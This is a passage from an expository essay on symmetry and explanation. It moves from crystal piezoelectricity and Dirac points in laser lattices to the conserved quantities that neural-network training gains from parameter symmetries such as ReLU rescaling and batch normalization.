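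Whether baryon number conservation explains the proton's stability therefore depends on whether the conservation law follows from a deeper symmetry, which nobody yet knows. As Lange points out, if it does, it is a constraint and can explain why protons last. If it is accidental, it merely reflects the interactions that happen to exist, and the proton's stability is instead part of the reason baryon number is conserved. An accidental symmetry of this sort is a by-product, like the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU network.

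## Crystals and engineered materials

Unlike the symmetries of space, the symmetries of materials are often chosen by people. An engineer who needs a crystal for a sensor picks one whose atoms form a suitable pattern, and physicists build materials with patterns not found in nature. If human choice alone stopped a symmetry from explaining anything, these symmetries shouldn't explain anything either.

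### Neumann's principle and Curie's principle

If a rotation or reflection leaves a crystal's structure unchanged, it must also leave each of the crystal's physical properties unchanged. Franz Neumann first stated this rule in lectures of 1873–74, according to the Online Dictionary of Crystallography's entry *Neumann's principle*. For example, a crystal's refractive index can vary with direction, and its values form an ellipsoid. The structure of a cubic crystal such as table salt is unchanged by a third of a turn about any of four axes. The only ellipsoid with all of those symmetries is a sphere, so light travels through salt at the same speed in every direction.

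Pierre Curie generalized the rule in 1894. Curie's principle holds that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects, so any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its cause. Brading and Castellani explain that an effect can still be more symmetric than its cause. For example, the refractive index of a salt crystal is the same in all directions, although the arrangement of its atoms is not. Curie wrote that "dissymmetry is what creates the phenomenon", meaning that a phenomenon can occur only if certain symmetries are absent.

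Curie was thinking of conditions that exist at the same time, such as a crystal's structure and its electrical state. Later philosophers turned his principle into a claim about change over time. John Earman proved this version, showing that if a system starts in a state with some symmetry, and deterministic laws preserve that symmetry, the system ends in a state that has it too. Brading and Castellani add that the premises about the starting state and the laws are not fully independent, because specifying either symmetry requires some background, such as space itself.

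### Why some crystals cannot be piezoelectric

Squeezing a piezoelectric crystal polarizes it electrically. Its positive and negative charges shift relative to each other, so one side becomes positive and the other negative. A crystal has a center of inversion if moving every atom from its position r, measured from some central point, to −r gives back the same crystal. No crystal with such a center can be piezoelectric, and we can show this in four steps.

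1. Squeezing applies two equal forces from opposite sides. Inversion moves each force to the other side and reverses its direction, so the pair of forces stays the same.
2. The crystal and the squeeze are therefore both unchanged by inversion. By Curie's principle, so is the polarization they produce.
3. Polarization is an arrow pointing from negative charge to positive charge, and inversion reverses it from P to −P.
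4. So P = −P, and only P = 0 satisfies this.

The International Union of Crystallography's teaching pamphlet *Neumann's Principle* gives the general rule for such calculations. Each component of the polarization is a sum of stresses, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the crystal, Pᵢ = Σ dᵢⱼₖ·σⱼₖ. Inversion reverses all three axes, which multiplies every coefficient by (−1)³ = −1. But inversion leaves the crystal unchanged, so the coefficients must also stay the same, which is possible only if they are all zero.

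A simple model shows how squeezing can polarize a crystal that has no center of inversion. In the model, a positive charge sits at the middle of a Y, with a negative charge at the end of each arm. Each arm contributes an arrow of length 1 to the polarization, and the three arrows, 120 degrees apart, cancel. Their vertical components are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Squeezing the Y from top and bottom tilts the two slanted arms toward the horizontal without changing their length, so their vertical components become −0.45 each. The total is then 0.1, and the Y is polarized. If the crystal had a center of inversion, it would contain an upside-down Y for every upright one. Each upside-down Y would contribute −0.1, so the crystal would have no net polarization.

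The argument assumes that the forces between charges are symmetric under inversion, which is an empirical claim about electromagnetism. The weak force lacks this symmetry, but it has a negligible effect on how charges shift in a squeezed crystal.

Crystallographers sort crystals into 32 symmetry classes, of which 21 lack a center of inversion. Klapper and Hahn (2006), in *Piezoelectricity*, note that one of the 21 has so many rotational symmetries that its piezoelectric coefficients are all zero, leaving 20 classes in which piezoelectricity can occur. Quartz belongs to one of them, but International Tables for Crystallography's *Symmetry properties* (2006) shows that squeezing quartz along its threefold axis produces no charge. We can't work out how strong the effect is in other directions from symmetry alone, because that also depends on the atoms and their bonds.

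The prohibition has still been useful. According to the Online Dictionary of Crystallography, Pierre Curie and his brother Jacques used symmetry to discover piezoelectricity in 1880, in quartz and tourmaline among other crystals. Crystallographers now also test whether a crystal is piezoelectric to find out whether it lacks a center of inversion.

The derivation does not depend on how the atoms came to be arranged. It applies equally to a quartz crystal from a mountainside and to one grown in a factory, and it would apply to a crystal that somebody designed atom by atom to have a center of inversion. The designer's intentions explain why the crystal has that center, and the center explains why squeezing the crystal produces no voltage.

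### A honeycomb made of laser light

Physicists can also build a lattice whose symmetry they can adjust while setting up an experiment. Overlapping laser beams form a regular pattern of bright and dark spots that can hold very cold atoms in place. One such pattern is a honeycomb, the arrangement of carbon atoms in graphene. The sites where the atoms sit fall into two groups, A and B, with each A site next to three B sites and each B site next to three A sites.

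Atoms this cold behave as waves that spread over many sites. A wave with a given wavelength and direction can have only certain energies, and across all wavelengths and directions these form ranges called bands. In a honeycomb, the two lowest bands touch at two points, called Dirac points. At each one, two different waves have the same energy, which physicists call a degeneracy.

We can see why with the arithmetic of the Y. At a Dirac point, the waves arriving at an A site from its three B neighbors are a third of a cycle apart, so they cancel. A wave on the A sites and a wave on the B sites therefore don't affect each other. If a half-turn of the lattice, which is inversion in two dimensions, swaps A and B without changing anything, the two waves must have equal energies. In the simplest model, measured from their average, the two energies are

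E = ±√(|f|² + Δ²/4),

where f is the combined influence of the three neighbors and Δ is the difference in energy between an A site and a B site. At a Dirac point f = 0, so the gap between the bands is exactly the size of Δ. Inversion symmetry makes Δ zero and closes the gap.

Fefferman and Weinstein (2012), in *Honeycomb Lattice Potentials and Dirac Points*, proved that the result does not depend on this simple model. A particle that obeys Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, has Dirac points in essentially any pattern with inversion symmetry and symmetry under a third of a turn, at almost any strength of the pattern. The proof allows for a countable set of exceptional strengths, and they did not know whether any exist besides zero. A small change that keeps inversion symmetry but breaks the third-of-a-turn symmetry typically moves the Dirac points, while one that breaks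 inversion symmetry can remove them.

*Creating, moving and merging Dirac points with a Fermi gas* (Tarruell, Greif and colleagues, 2011) tested this with about 50,000 potassium atoms and infrared lasers. The team made the A sites deeper or shallower than the B sites by changing the frequency difference between two beams. They then pushed the atoms gently with a magnetic force, which carried them through the band and back. Atoms that pass a point where the bands touch move into the upper band, but a gap between the bands makes this less likely.

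The fraction of atoms in the upper band peaked at a frequency difference of 384.7 MHz and fell off evenly on both sides. A separate calibration with rubidium atoms put the symmetric setting at 388 ± 4 MHz. The method could not resolve energy gaps much smaller than about 89 Hz (expressed as a frequency), about 2% of the 4,600 Hz that the two bands span. So the experiment located the symmetric point well but could not show that the gap there was exactly zero.

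Tarruell and colleagues also made it easier for atoms to hop in one direction than in the other. The two Dirac points moved toward each other, merged and disappeared, and a gap opened even though the A and B sites were still equivalent. Inversion symmetry therefore guarantees Dirac points only together with the third-of-a-turn symmetry, or with some other reason for the three neighbors' contributions to cancel.

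The same laboratory later broke a second symmetry. Jotzu, Messer and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realisation of the topological Haldane model with ultracold fermions*, shook the lattice 4,000 times a second. Shaking it in a straight line looks the same in a film run backward, but shaking it in a circle does not, because clockwise becomes counterclockwise. Circular shaking thus breaks time-reversal symmetry, and this too opens a gap. With both symmetries broken, the gaps at the two Dirac points are

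G = |Δ + T·sin φ| and G = |Δ − T·sin φ|,

where φ is 0 for a straight line and 90 degrees for a circle, and T was about 88 Hz by the team's calculation. With circular shaking and Δ = 88 Hz, for example, one gap should close while the other widens to 176 Hz. The team measured the two points separately and found that the settings at which each gap closed agreed with the theory, with no numbers adjusted to fit.

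Breaking either symmetry opens a similar gap, but the atoms move differently. They showed no net sideways drift when the team broke only inversion symmetry, but did drift sideways when it broke only time-reversal symmetry. Reversing the shaking reversed this drift. The theorist Duncan Haldane had described this second arrangement in 1988, and physicists had doubted that anyone would realize it in a material.

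Similar behavior appears in systems made of very different things. In *Direct Observation of Valley-polarized Topological Edge States in Designer Surface Plasmon Crystals*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2017) printed six-bladed copper shapes 12 mm apart on a circuit board. When all the blades were 5.55 mm long, the calculated microwave bands touched at 7.61 GHz. The team then broke a mirror symmetry by making three blades on each shape 5.3 mm long and the other three 5.8 mm. Their simulation predicted a gap from 7.05 to 8.12 GHz, and they measured one from 7.28 to 8.42 GHz. They attributed the shift of about 3.7% to fabrication errors.

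*Colloquium* (2026), a review of related materials, describes the merging of Dirac points, which was first seen with cold atoms and then in arrays of microwave resonators and of waveguides for light. Real lattices only approximate the ideal. *Synthetic Polariton Matter in the solid state* (2026) reports a honeycomb lattice for light whose bands cross at six points on the edge of the diagram, as in graphene, but are less symmetric than the simplest model predicts.

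### Choosing a structure and choosing its laws

In all these experiments, the builders chose the structure but not the laws of nature that determined how it behaved. Wu's team made three blades half a millimeter longer than the others, but they couldn't choose how microwaves would respond, so the measurement could have contradicted their expectations. A chosen symmetry can therefore explain a material's behavior, and even predict behavior nobody has yet observed, provided that the designer doesn't also choose the laws connecting structure to behavior.

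In a neural network, engineers seem to choose both the loss and the rule that moves the weights. The architecture and the data together determine the loss for every setting of the weights, much as lasers can determine an atom's energy at every position. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, treat the loss as potential energy and the training rule as kinetic energy. In mechanics, people can often change the potential energy, but in a network they can change the kinetic energy too.

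One reply is that nobody chooses what follows from a rule. People invented chess, but nobody decided that a knight cannot start in one corner, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. Each move takes the knight to a square of the other color, so after the 63 moves needed to visit every square, it must be on a different color from the one it started on, but opposite corners have the same color. This explains why the route is impossible, and the inventors could not have made it possible without changing the rules.

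In gradient descent, a step with learning rate η near the bottom of a valley in the loss multiplies a weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the valley's curvature. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so the weight moves farther away with each step. The threshold between these behaviors is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here, and an engineer can move it by choosing η but can't change the 2.

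*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* recounts that when researchers train a typical network by gradient descent on all its data at once, the steepest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Researchers had to discover this behavior by experiment, even though they had written the training rule themselves. Theorists can largely explain why the curvature stops rising, but they still lack a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

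However, the optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights, could have been different. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. The paper calls for engineers to design optimizers to produce particular properties, as they already do with architectures. If this argument is right, explaining a network by "the laws of training" may mean citing another design decision.

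Tanaka and Kunin describe each step of gradient descent as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the current weights, with closeness measured as straight-line distance. An engineer can choose another measure of distance, which gives a different training rule. The rescaling symmetry of a ReLU network changes straight-line distances, which is why the rescaled network in the earlier example took a different training step. Natural gradient descent uses a distance that such symmetries leave unchanged, at least when the steps are very small. The engineer can therefore decide whether the "law" of training shares a symmetry of the loss, and that decision affects which quantities training conserves.

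The contrast with physics is less sharp than it looks, because physicists also sometimes choose the laws at one level. The atoms in the shaken honeycomb obey Schrödinger's equation, but over times longer than one shake they follow a simpler effective equation, whose terms the experimenters set by adjusting the shaking. Anyone who studied only the slower motion would take that equation for the law. But the experimenters can set its terms only because the atoms obey Schrödinger's equation, which the experimenters did not choose and which could have made the shaking fail. A training rule has no such law beneath it, only the arithmetic that the computer carries out.

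I think the first side is right about whether an explanation is possible, and the second is right about what it has to include. A training rule's consequences are real even though someone chose the rule. But the explanation has to include the rule among its premises, and it applies only to rules that share the relevant feature.

 

Reordering hidden neurons passes this test because gradient descent, like most other optimizers in use, applies the same formula to every neuron. Results that rely on permutation symmetry should therefore hold under a different optimizer, but those that rely on rescaling have to be checked for each optimizer separately.

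## Rescaling symmetry and the quantities that training conserves

The closest counterpart to Noether's theorem in deep learning concerns the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. For any hidden neuron, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant throughout training under gradient flow, whatever the data. In the two-neuron network used earlier, neuron A has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 4, so this quantity is 1 + 4 − 16 = −11. Rescaling the neuron to incoming weights 2 and 4 and outgoing weight 2 changes it to 4 + 16 − 4 = 16.

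The proof of the conservation law takes a few lines. It is harder to say whether the law explains anything about training, because the value of the conserved quantity differs between networks that compute the same function.

### Two weights, worked by hand

The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, so that f(x) = w₁w₂x, where w₁ is the incoming weight and w₂ the outgoing one. (As long as w₁ and x are positive, adding a ReLU changes nothing.) We train it on a single example, x = 1 with correct answer 4, and take half the squared error as the loss:

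L = ½(w₁w₂ − 4)².

Suppose the weights start at (2, 1), so the output is 2. The loss changes with w₁ at the rate (w₁w₂ − 4)·w₂ = −2, and with w₂ at the rate (w₁w₂ − 4)·w₁ = −4. These two rates make up the gradient, (−2, −4).

Rescaling by a factor just above 1 raises w₁ slightly and lowers w₂ slightly, each in proportion to its size. This moves the weights in the direction (w₁, −w₂), which is (2, −1) here. The loss doesn't change in that direction, so the gradient must be perpendicular to it. Their dot product is (−2)(2) + (−4)(−1) = 0.

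Gradient flow moves the weights against the gradient, so w₁ grows at rate 2 and w₂ at rate 4. The square w₁² grows at rate 2·w₁·2 = 8, and w₂² at rate 2·w₂·4 = 8, so the difference w₁² − w₂² stays at 3. It remains 3 throughout the flow because the gradient is perpendicular to (w₁, −w₂) everywhere.

This lets us calculate the final weights without simulating training. They must satisfy both w₁w₂ = 4 and w₁² − w₂² = 3, and the only positive solution is near (2.40, 1.66). *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the general formula. If h is the starting value of w₁² − w₂² and y is the target for w₁w₂, then w₁² ends at ½(h + √(h² + 4y²)).

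Now start instead at (1.414, 1.414), where both weights are √2. This network computes the same function as the first, 2x, but its difference is 0, and it ends at (2, 2). The two trained networks again compute the same function, 4x. They get there at different speeds, though. The output w₁w₂ changes at the rate

(4 − w₁w₂)(w₁² + w₂²),

which is 10 for the first start and 8 for the second, a ratio of 5 to 4. The first network's output reaches 3.9 after about 0.41 units of training time and the second's after about 0.46.

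### The general theorem

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to any symmetry of the loss that we can apply by a small amount. Let θ be the list of all the weights and ξ the direction in which the symmetry starts to move them. The gradient is always perpendicular to ξ. Under one further condition, the dot product θ·ξ stays constant under gradient flow.

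The theorem needs the condition because θ·ξ can change in two ways during training. The first is through the motion of the weights, which contributes zero because they move along −g, perpendicular to ξ. The second is through ξ itself, which depends on the weights. This contributes −θ·(Jg), where the matrix J holds the rates at which ξ changes with each weight, so the condition is θ·(Jg) = 0. For rescaling, ξ = (w₁, −w₂), and the second contribution is −(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂), which is zero because g is perpendicular to ξ. The conserved quantity θ·ξ is then w₁² − w₂².

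Kunin and colleagues apply the theorem to three kinds of symmetry. The first occurs in the many networks that end in a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so the sum of the corresponding weights stays constant. The second is the scale symmetry created by a normalization layer, which keeps the sum of the squared weights constant. The third is rescaling symmetry, which keeps constant the difference between the sum of the squared incoming weights, including any bias, and the sum of the squared outgoing weights.

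The extra condition is stricter than necessary. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example f(x) = w₁·e^(2w₂)·x, whose output stays the same if we add s to w₂ and multiply w₁ by e^(−2s). This symmetry fails the condition, and θ·ξ is not constant, but gradient flow still conserves w₂ − w₁².

### Finite steps, weight decay and noise

Real training takes steps of finite size. One step with learning rate 0.1 from (2, 1) leads to (2.2, 1.4), and the difference of squares falls from 3 to 4.84 − 1.96 = 2.88. The step is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, but it is straight, so it leaves the hyperbola w₁² − w₂² = 3, where the weights would have to stay for the difference to be conserved.

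In this example, each step multiplies the difference by exactly 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the error. Halving the learning rate cuts how much the difference shrinks per step to a quarter, though training then needs about twice as many steps. The shrinkage also slows toward zero as the error falls. With η = 0.1, the difference settles near 2.85, and the weights end near (2.38, 1.68).

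Kunin and colleagues derived a formula for the drift in larger networks. It includes weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. If D is the difference of squares and λ the strength of the weight decay, then

D(t) = e^(−2λt)·D(0) + η·∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−s))·(|g_in|² − |g_out|²) ds,

where g_in and g_out are the parts of the gradient that belong to the incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay makes the starting value fade exponentially. The integral gives the effect of finite steps, and for the first step above it comes to about 0.1 × 0.1 × (4 − 16) = −0.12, which is the fall from 3 to 2.88. Setting η and λ to zero recovers the conservation law.

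Kunin and colleagues tested these formulas on VGG-16, an image-recognition network, using Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small labeled photographs. They trained for 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 images and several strengths of weight decay. Individual weights moved erratically, but the combinations of weights associated with the symmetries followed smooth curves that matched the formulas almost perfectly. In the version of the network with batch normalization, the formulas could describe 12,751 such combinations.

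Only the softmax sums could be predicted at the start of training, since they depend only on their starting values and the weight decay. The formula for the rescaling difference depends on the sizes of the gradients throughout training, which the researchers had to measure during the run. All these results follow from the update rule by algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that smooth curves are a good approximation to thousands of separate steps.

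Random batches also cause drift. The symmetry holds for any data, so each batch's gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, and the noise never pushes the weights along it. But a noisy step can move the weights off the hyperbola just as an ordinary step can, and noisy steps continue even after the average gradient reaches zero.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) gives a formula for this drift in an idealized form of noisy training. A conserved quantity rises if increasing it along its symmetry direction would make the gradients less noisy, and falls if that would make them noisier.

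We can see this in the two-weight network if the target varies randomly around 4 from one step to the next. The total noise is then proportional to w₁² + w₂², and among the weights with w₁w₂ = 4 it is smallest at (2, 2). The error never settles at zero, so the factor 1 − η²e² keeps shrinking the difference, which gradient flow would have preserved. With a learning rate of 0.01 and targets that typically differ from 4 by about 1, the difference falls by roughly 0.01% per step and halves in about 7,000 steps.

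Nguyen and Montúfar checked how well such laws hold in a small language model. The model had six layers of six attention heads, and they trained it on Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps of plain gradient descent on random batches, with no weight decay. In an attention head, the query and key matrices, Q and K, affect the output only through the product QKᵀ, so gradient flow conserves every entry of QᵀQ − KᵀK. A similar law holds for the value and output matrices.

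As a control, the two researchers also tracked the corresponding sums, such as QᵀQ + KᵀK, which no symmetry keeps constant. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially those for queries and keys. But for the value and output matrices in two layers, the differences drifted less only for the first 5,000 steps. The model learned well throughout, so approximate conservation is compatible with useful training, though the conservation may not last through a long run.

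### How close this is to Noether's theorem

Noether's theorem needs a Lagrangian, and gradient flow doesn't come from one. Tanaka and Kunin found a way around this by looking more closely at finite steps. Gradient descent with learning rate η follows the path of the equation

(η/2)·q̈ + q̇ = −∇L

more closely than it follows gradient flow. Here q is the list of weights, and the dots stand for velocity and acceleration as before. This is the equation for a particle of mass η/2 pushed downhill through a thick fluid, and it does have a Lagrangian, e^(2t/η)·(¼η·|q̇|² − L). The factor that grows with time produces the friction. The same device works for the ball in syrup, but there it yields only the constant e^(ct/m)·mv, a roundabout way of writing that the momentum mv decays exponentially.

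This Lagrangian gives a conserved quantity only if both the loss and the kinetic term have the symmetry. Rotating or shifting the weights doesn't change their speeds, so the kinetic term stays the same. Multiplying the weights by a number multiplies their speeds too, which changes the kinetic term. Tanaka and Kunin call this kinetic symmetry breaking and derived an equation for how Noether's quantity changes as a result.

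They left ReLU's rescaling symmetry to future work, but the same failure occurs in the two-weight network. Rescaling increases one weight's velocity and decreases the other's, so the kinetic energy changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the squared speeds. At the starting point (2, 1), the speeds are 2 and 4, so this difference is 4 − 16 = −12, the same number that appeared in the calculation of the fall from 3 to 2.88.

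As the learning rate goes to zero, so does the particle's mass, and Noether's quantity becomes zero rather than just constant. Without its factor of mass, that quantity for the two weights is w₁ẇ₁ − w₂ẇ₂, which is half the rate at which w₁² − w₂² changes. The difference of squares, which gradient flow conserves, is therefore like a position rather than a momentum. If a ball of almost no mass sits in syrup with no force on it, its momentum is zero and its position stays constant. Two carts with a constant total momentum, by contrast, can keep moving along the track.

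### Momentum and other optimizers

In machine learning, momentum is a technique in which each step follows a running average of recent gradients, which gives the weights something like inertia. Kunin and colleagues showed that, under momentum, the sums and differences above behave like a mass on a spring, with the friction set by the momentum coefficient and the stiffness by the weight decay. At ordinary settings, the friction is strong enough that the values decay smoothly. When the momentum coefficient is raised to 0.99, the theory predicts oscillations, and the softmax sums in VGG-16 did oscillate.

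*Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) studies conservation laws when the inertia does not vanish. It allows a conserved quantity to depend on time and on the weights' velocities as well as on the weights, and gives an exact test for whether a quantity is conserved. It also connects the possible laws to those of ordinary gradient flow, so results about that simpler case carry over.

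Inertia can break the conservation of w₁² − w₂². If the two weights start from rest at (2, 1), w₂ soon moves faster than w₁, and w₁² − w₂² begins to fall even with infinitely small steps. Inertia has the opposite effect for rotations. We can rotate the hidden neurons of a linear network into one another without changing the output. Gradient flow has no conserved quantity corresponding to this symmetry, but with inertia there is one, the weights' angular momentum multiplied by a factor that grows with time. Its value is zero when training starts from rest, as it normally does. If the learning rate is very small at a fixed momentum coefficient, inertia becomes negligible and the weights follow gradient flow, only faster, so w₁² − w₂² is conserved again.

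Other optimizers conserve other things. The table gives three rules for the two-weight network, all with infinitely small steps and starting from (2, 1).

| Training rule | What stays constant | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | w₁² − w₂² = 3 | (2.40, 1.66) |
| Gradient flow with twice the learning rate for w₁ | ½w₁² − w₂² = 1 | (2.60, 1.54) |
| Every weight moves at the same speed, in the direction that lowers the loss | w₁ − w₂ = 1 | (2.56, 1.56) |

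The last rule is a crude version of Adam, an optimizer often used for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Whether the difference-of-squares law applies to a language model depends on how the model was trained.

We can also hold the optimizer fixed and change the symmetry. If the hidden neuron squares its input, f(x) = w₂(w₁x)², and multiplying w₁ by a while dividing w₂ by a² leaves f unchanged. Gradient flow then conserves w₁² − 2w₂². More generally, if the activation function raises its input to the power r, the conserved quantity is w₁² − r·w₂². Nguyen and Montúfar proved that laws of this form are the complete set for a broad class of deep networks with such activations.

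In physics, the symmetry and the conservation law each follow from the other, so the mathematics leaves open which explains which. In a network, changing the optimizer changes the conserved quantity but not the symmetry, which belongs to the architecture. Changing the architecture can change both. The conserved quantity therefore depends on both the symmetry and the training rule, but the symmetry does not depend on the conserved quantity. By French and Saatsi's standard, this makes the symmetry and the engineer's choice of optimizer genuine parts of the explanation.

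### Four symmetries and three conserved quantities

Nguyen and Montúfar proved that, under gradient flow, independent conservation laws always yield independent symmetries of the loss, at least for small transformations, but not every symmetry has a conservation law.

If a function h of the weights stays constant during training on every dataset, its gradient, the direction in which h rises fastest, must be perpendicular to every gradient of the loss. Moving the weights in that direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the conserved quantity h gives a symmetry of the loss.

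To go the other way, we start with a symmetry and its direction ξ at each point, and look for a function h whose gradient is ξ. Such a function may not exist. If the symmetry is a rotation, ξ points around a circle, so h would have to rise all the way around and yet return to its starting value. The general test is whether ∂ξᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂ξⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair of weights θᵢ and θⱼ, which is true for rescaling but not for rotation.

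Their example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It has eight weights. Mixing the two hidden neurons, as any linear network allows, gives four independent symmetries:

- rescale the first hidden neuron;
- rescale the second;
- stretch the pair along one diagonal and squeeze it along the other;
- rotate the two neurons into each other.

The two rescalings give the familiar difference of squares for each neuron. The stretch gives a third conserved quantity, which is the sum of the products of the two neurons' matching outgoing weights minus the same sum for their incoming weights. The rotation adds no new quantity, and Nguyen and Montúfar show that no fourth independent conserved quantity exists.

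Parking a car gives some idea of why. A driver can't move a car directly sideways but can shift it sideways by combining forward and backward moves with turns of the wheel. At any moment, the gradients from all possible datasets span only four of the eight directions in the space of weights, but training on one dataset and then another can also move the weights in a fifth direction. If we draw each hidden neuron's two outgoing weights as an arrow in a plane, this fifth direction turns both arrows by the same angle and leaves the incoming weights unchanged. (Unlike the rotation in the list, this changes what the network computes.) The arrows keep their lengths and the angle between them, so the three quantities stay the same. Training can therefore reach a five-dimensional set of weights, and 8 − 5 = 3 quantities remain constant.

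Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) had already found this gap in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*. For a linear network with n hidden neurons, they counted n² dimensions of symmetry (if the other layers are at least as wide) but only n(n + 1)/2 conserved quantities. With 100 hidden neurons, there are 10,000 dimensions of symmetry and 5,050 conserved quantities. For rotations, they could derive only a relation between velocities, in which the angular momenta of the two layers cancel.

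The gap limits what we can work out from the start of training. In the two-weight network, the single conserved value determined the final weights. When Nguyen and Montúfar's network learns to multiply its inputs by a fixed number, the three conserved values only narrow the final weights to a family of solutions related by rotations and reflections. They do determine how strongly each layer stretches its inputs in different directions, so an engineer could choose starting weights that keep these stretches even.

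### Whether the conserved values matter

A fair objection to treating these laws as important is that they simply reflect the loss being flat along the rescaling direction. Training doesn't push the weights that way, so the conserved value only records which of many equivalent networks training randomly started from. Networks that differ only by a rescaling give identical outputs, whereas in physics different conserved values usually go with different behavior. At a given energy, for example, a planet with less angular momentum passes closer to its star.

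Conserved quantities are easy to find. For a fixed dataset, gradient flow follows a single path from each starting point, and any smooth label for the paths is conserved. For example, if the two-weight network has a tanh activation and is trained on a single input x, then w₂² − sinh²(w₁x)/x² stays constant, even though tanh has no rescaling symmetry. But this formula depends on x and fails when the training data contain several inputs. The rescaling symmetry gives a formula that we can write down in advance and that holds for every dataset.

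The objection is right that the value makes no difference to what a network computes now. It does make a difference to what the network computes later. If p is the output w₁w₂ and h the conserved difference, the sum w₁² + w₂² equals √(h² + 4p²), so under gradient flow

dp/dt = (4 − p)·√(h² + 4p²).

The equation for how the output changes during training contains h, so two networks with the same output but different h learn at different speeds, just as two planets at the same distance from a star but with different angular momentum follow different orbits.

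The difference in speed can be large, and in a slightly bigger network it affects which function training finds. Take two inputs, each with its own hidden neuron, so that f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. Both incoming weights u start at 10 in network A and at 0.1 in network B. The outgoing weights v start at zero in both, so both networks initially output zero for every input. B is A with its neurons rescaled by a factor of 100. We train each by gradient flow on one example, the input (2, 1) with target 4.

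Network A's output starts to move 10,000 times as fast as B's. More importantly, the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ end at different values, near 1.60 and 0.80 in A and near 1.965 and 0.07 in B. Both fit the training example, since 2 × 1.60 + 0.80 and 2 × 1.965 + 0.07 both equal 4. But for the new input (0, 1), A outputs 0.80 and B outputs 0.07. The two networks began as the same function and trained on the same example, but learned different functions. The conserved differences, which are 100 for each neuron in A and 0.01 for each in B, determine the result together with the training example.

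This couldn't happen in the first two-weight network, because only one function of the form f(x) = w₁w₂x fits the data. Large networks can usually represent many functions that fit the training data, so they are more like the second case.

Zhao and colleagues found effects on speed in two other worked cases. One is a simple bowl-shaped loss without a network, so it shows little about neural networks in particular. In the other, the network reduces to pairs of weights whose sum of squares stays constant, and each pair's contribution to the output changes at a rate inversely proportional to that sum. A larger conserved value therefore slows learning in this network, whereas it speeds learning up in the network w₁w₂x. Zhao and colleagues also trained larger networks from different conserved values and found that these values affect the curvature of the loss around the solution. Gradient flow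 somewhat exaggerates the gains in speed, because in the network w₁w₂x the sum w₁² + w₂² that speeds up the output also sets the curvature at the solution, which limits the learning rate an engineer can use.

Theorists also use these quantities to reduce the number of unknowns in their analyses. Yang and Ziyin note that analyses of two-layer ReLU networks often use the rescaling law to determine the size of each outgoing weight from the size of the incoming ones.

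In practice the conserved values may not vary much. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 random starts for each of several small networks, using a standard method that scales the spread of the weights to the size of each layer. The values clustered in a narrow range, although in principle they have no upper limit. Ordinary training therefore reaches only a small part of the possible solutions. The conserved values probably explain little about why two networks started in the usual way turn out differently, and more about why changing how the starting weights are chosen can change what a network learns.

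## Normalization layers and the speed of learning

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization to speed up training. The inputs to each neuron drift during training because the weights in earlier layers keep changing, and Ioffe and Szegedy thought this drift slowed learning. Batch normalization standardizes each neuron's summed input. As a side effect, it gives networks a scale symmetry in the weights just before each normalization layer. From this symmetry and the training rule, researchers have worked out how long those weight vectors become and how far they rotate at each step.

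### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

Batch normalization works on a batch, the group of examples that a network processes together in one training step. For each neuron, it takes the summed inputs z across the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

ẑ = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β.

Training also adjusts γ, called the gain, and β, so the neuron can still cover any range of values.

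Suppose three examples give a neuron the summed inputs 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is about 1.63, so the normalized values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If we double the neuron's incoming weights, the sums become 4, 8 and 12. The mean and standard deviation also double, so the normalized values stay the same.

Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, takes the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons in a layer for a single example. Doubling one neuron's weights therefore changes the normalized values of the others. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) notes that this symmetry holds only if all the layer's weights are scaled together. Output layers usually have no normalization after them, so they lack the symmetry. According to *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020),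 an engineer can extend the symmetry to the whole network by holding the output weights fixed and putting batch normalization after every linear step.

### Why gradient steps lengthen the weights

A third method, weight normalization, divides a neuron's summed input by the length of its weight vector, and it gives the simplest example. Take a neuron with two weights and train it on the input (0, 1) with target 0. The squared error is

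L = w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²),

which is 0.64 at (3, 4) and also at (6, 8).

At (3, 4) the gradient is (−0.1536, 0.1152). It is perpendicular to the weights, since 3 × (−0.1536) + 4 × 0.1152 = 0, as the scale symmetry requires. At (6, 8) the gradient is half as large, because a vector twice as long has to move twice as far to turn by the same angle. For any scale-invariant loss, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c.

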